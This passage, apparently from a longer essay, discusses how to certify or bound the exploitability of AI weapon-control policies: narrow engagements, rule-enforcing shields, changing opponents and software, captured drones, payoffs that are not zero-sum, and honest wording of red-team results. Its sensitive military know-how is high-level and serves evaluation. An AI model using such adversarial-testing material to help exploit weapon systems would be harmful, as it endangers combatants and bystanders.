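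No exploitability figure is publicly known for any tested or fielded weapon policy. Militaries may have classified figures. Any such figures are probably lower bounds, obtained by training opponents to exploit the policy, because proving an upper bound would require methods that are already hard to apply to much smaller problems.

### Where certification is most plausible

Policies for narrow engagements would be easiest to certify. A system that defends a fixed site against incoming missiles for 30 seconds has fewer states, shorter fights and a clearer payoff than an aircraft on patrol. The Department of Defense directive also exempts such systems from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they engage only objects such as missiles or vehicles, though they still have to pass testing.

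Limiting the policy's own actions, for example to eight manoeuvres, also makes a proof easier because a verifier has fewer cases to check. The bound remains valid because the real policy has the same limits. Leaving actions out of the opponent's list makes the proof easier too, but the bound is then guaranteed only if no opponent uses them.

Other proofs can require almost no analysis of the neural network. Engineers can put a small program between the network and the controls to block any command that breaks a fixed rule, such as firing outside a stated area or after a deadline. The directive already requires weapons to complete engagements within time and area limits or, if they cannot, to stop or request operator input. A proof about the small program holds whatever the network outputs and whatever the opponent does, provided the clock and position readings are correct. The program limits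 the harm the weapon can cause, but the proof does not show how often the weapon wins, and a policy that never fires would pass.

Randomised policies could reduce exploitability, because both aircraft in the simulated fight choose their actions at the same time, as players do in Colonel Blotto.

However, randomness makes ordinary testing harder, because testers may have to repeat the same situation hundreds of times to see a rare but dangerous action once. Reading the probabilities directly from the network avoids this problem. Commanders may also object to a weapon whose next action they can't predict, since the directive requires systems to function as anticipated. An evaluator could answer that the range of possible actions is fixed and known in advance, but that won't satisfy some commanders.

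### Opponents and software that change

A bound covers only the opponents in Σ, and a military opponent has a strong incentive to acquire equipment that Σ leaves out. The best remedy is to define Σ more broadly than current intelligence suggests and renew the certificate regularly. For example, Σ could include aircraft with 20% more thrust than any known model. This would cover modest upgrades but loosen the bound, and no margin on thrust would cover a new kind of sensor. Renewal must also keep up with opponents' changes. If they make an important change every month and each renewal takes three months, the certificate will almost never be in force.

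The policy may change even faster. DARPA reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 X-62A test flights. The Hindustan Times reports that the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed US jet, switched between two companies' autonomy programs during a flight. A separate certificate for each program wouldn't cover the switch. Suppose one program always passes an obstacle on the left and the other always passes it on the right. Each is safe alone, but switching between them at the wrong moment could cause a crash. The switching rule is part of the policy, so the proof has to cover it too.

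A very small update, such as a minor correction, may not need a new proof. If a verifier shows that the update changes the probability of any set of actions by at most δ in every state, then, as with simulator errors, the opponent's average can rise by at most 2Hδ over H decisions. If δ is 0.00001 and H is 3,000, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.16. Retraining usually changes a network far more than that.

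The Department of War already allows temporary approvals for counter-drone systems, according to a release reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. It also tells the armed services not to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. That rule avoids wasted work, but a change in the opponent could invalidate an exploitability bound even if the system, configuration and use stay the same.

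An expiry rule also depends on someone noticing the change. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so this may change, but without monitoring, an expired certificate could easily remain in use.

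### Captured systems

An opponent who recovers a crashed weapon can learn a great deal about its software. The Hindustan Times reports that Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage after a Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The computer module wasn't encrypted, so they could read the drone's navigation images and the code specifying what it had been trained to attack. There is no indication that they recovered a policy they could run in a simulator.

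A valid upper bound on exploitability already covers an opponent who captures the weapon and learns its policy completely. Capture would still matter if it let the opponent predict the policy's random choices. Engineers can reduce that risk by drawing random numbers from a physical source during the fight instead of storing them or a reusable seed on the weapon.

The capture of a weapon does more damage to claims based on failed attacks. If testers could only watch the policy play, their failure to beat it is weak evidence of how it would fare against an opponent who can practise against an exact copy for months. Every weapon with the same software shares the same weakness. The directive requires anti-tamper protection, which may delay an opponent, but no one can be sure how long it will last. Testers should therefore have at least as much access as a capture would provide, including the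 network's weights. If they didn't have that access, their claim should expire as soon as a weapon is lost.

### Payoffs that are not zero-sum

War isn't a zero-sum game, because both sides may prefer to avoid a collision and harm to bystanders may benefit no one. In the Zaporizhzhia attack, the drone was probably aimed at propane tanks at a petrol station, but it hit an apartment building and killed three people. This would score the same as an ordinary miss under a payoff that counted only hits on the intended target.

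A worst-case bound limits how much any opponent can make the policy lose, so it remains valid even when a real opponent has other aims, though it may be very pessimistic. Choosing what counts as a loss is the harder problem, and it can't be settled by proof.

An evaluator can partly avoid that choice by proving a separate bound for each kind of harm. Suppose no opponent can make the policy lose its aircraft in more than 20% of fights, or cause an unintended engagement in more than 0.1%. Someone who considers an unintended engagement 100 times as bad as losing an aircraft can then calculate that the average harm is at most

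0.2 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.3

Someone with different priorities can use other weights without repeating the proof. The total may be too high, since one opponent might not be able to cause both worst cases. It also leaves out any unlisted harm.

### Several parties at once

A real engagement may involve several aircraft on each side, as well as civilians. As in other games with more than two players, a tester can treat everyone outside the policy's control as a single adversary. Friendly aircraft flown by fixed software can count as part of the policy. Because friendly human pilots are outside its control, the proof must either make assumptions about their behaviour or cover the worst they could do.

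The resulting bound may be too loose to use, because it assumes that civilians coordinate with the enemy and that friendly pilots may turn against the policy. Each extra aircraft also adds about seven dimensions, which multiplies the size of a grid with 81 points per dimension by about 2 × 10^13.

Supporters of certification can reasonably reply that a clearly labeled bound for one opponent is still useful, just as a crash test is useful even though it doesn't reproduce every accident. But a buyer could wrongly assume that a certificate for one-against-one fights also covers fights against a group, where two opponents may achieve together what neither could alone.

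### Wording a limited claim

Until someone proves an upper bound for a realistic weapon policy, evaluators can make smaller claims. The most useful is that particular teams, with stated access and resources, failed to find an exploit. A report might read as follows, again with invented figures:

Three teams attacked version 7 of the policy in version 2.3 of the simulator between March and May. Each team had the network's weights and 2,000 GPU-days. The strongest exploiter averaged −0.12 over 10,000 new fights, with a margin of error of 0.02. The teams found eight of the ten weaknesses that a separate group had planted in copies of the policy. These results do not set an upper bound on how much another opponent could win.

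To measure how good the teams are at finding exploits, a separate group plants a known weakness in each of several copies of the policy, and the teams attack the copies without knowing what to look for. If the teams find eight out of ten, that suggests a success rate of 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than natural ones. Weaknesses that earlier exploiters found in real policies would make a better test, if the teams don't already know about them.

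A success rate allows an evaluator to estimate how much a failed search should change people's minds. Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that the policy has a serious weakness, and the teams would find one 80% of the time. After the teams fail, the chance that a weakness exists is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%

If the teams' true success rate is only 44%, the answer is 36%. In both cases, the search provides evidence, but far less than a proof would.

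Hiring several teams helps most if they use different methods, since similar searches tend to miss the same weaknesses. The report should therefore cover each team's method and whether the teams shared code or results.

An evaluator can also make a claim about a fixed list of opponents. If the policy loses by at most 0.1 on average to each opponent on the list, it also loses by at most 0.1 on average to anyone who picks one of them at random before each fight and plays that strategy throughout. The claim doesn't cover an opponent who switches between listed strategies during a fight, because the combination is a new strategy that the evaluator hasn't measured.

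To show that a new version is harder to exploit, evaluators need to put the same search effort into finding exploits against both versions. They should also run every exploiter that beat an earlier version, in case the new exploiters have stalled, as some did against KataGo. If an old exploiter still wins where the new ones failed, its result is the best available lower bound on the new version's exploitability.

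An evaluator should name the opponents, the access and the budget in the same sentence as the result, so that anyone who quotes the result is likely to quote the limits too. "Robust", "secure" and "tested against adaptive adversaries" are poor substitutes, because a reader can't tell which opponents they cover. A second team should be able to check the claim from the frozen policy, the simulator, the exploiters and the fight records. If secrecy prevents publication, an independent group with clearance can repeat the final fights and use part of its budget to try an attack that the original teams didn't.
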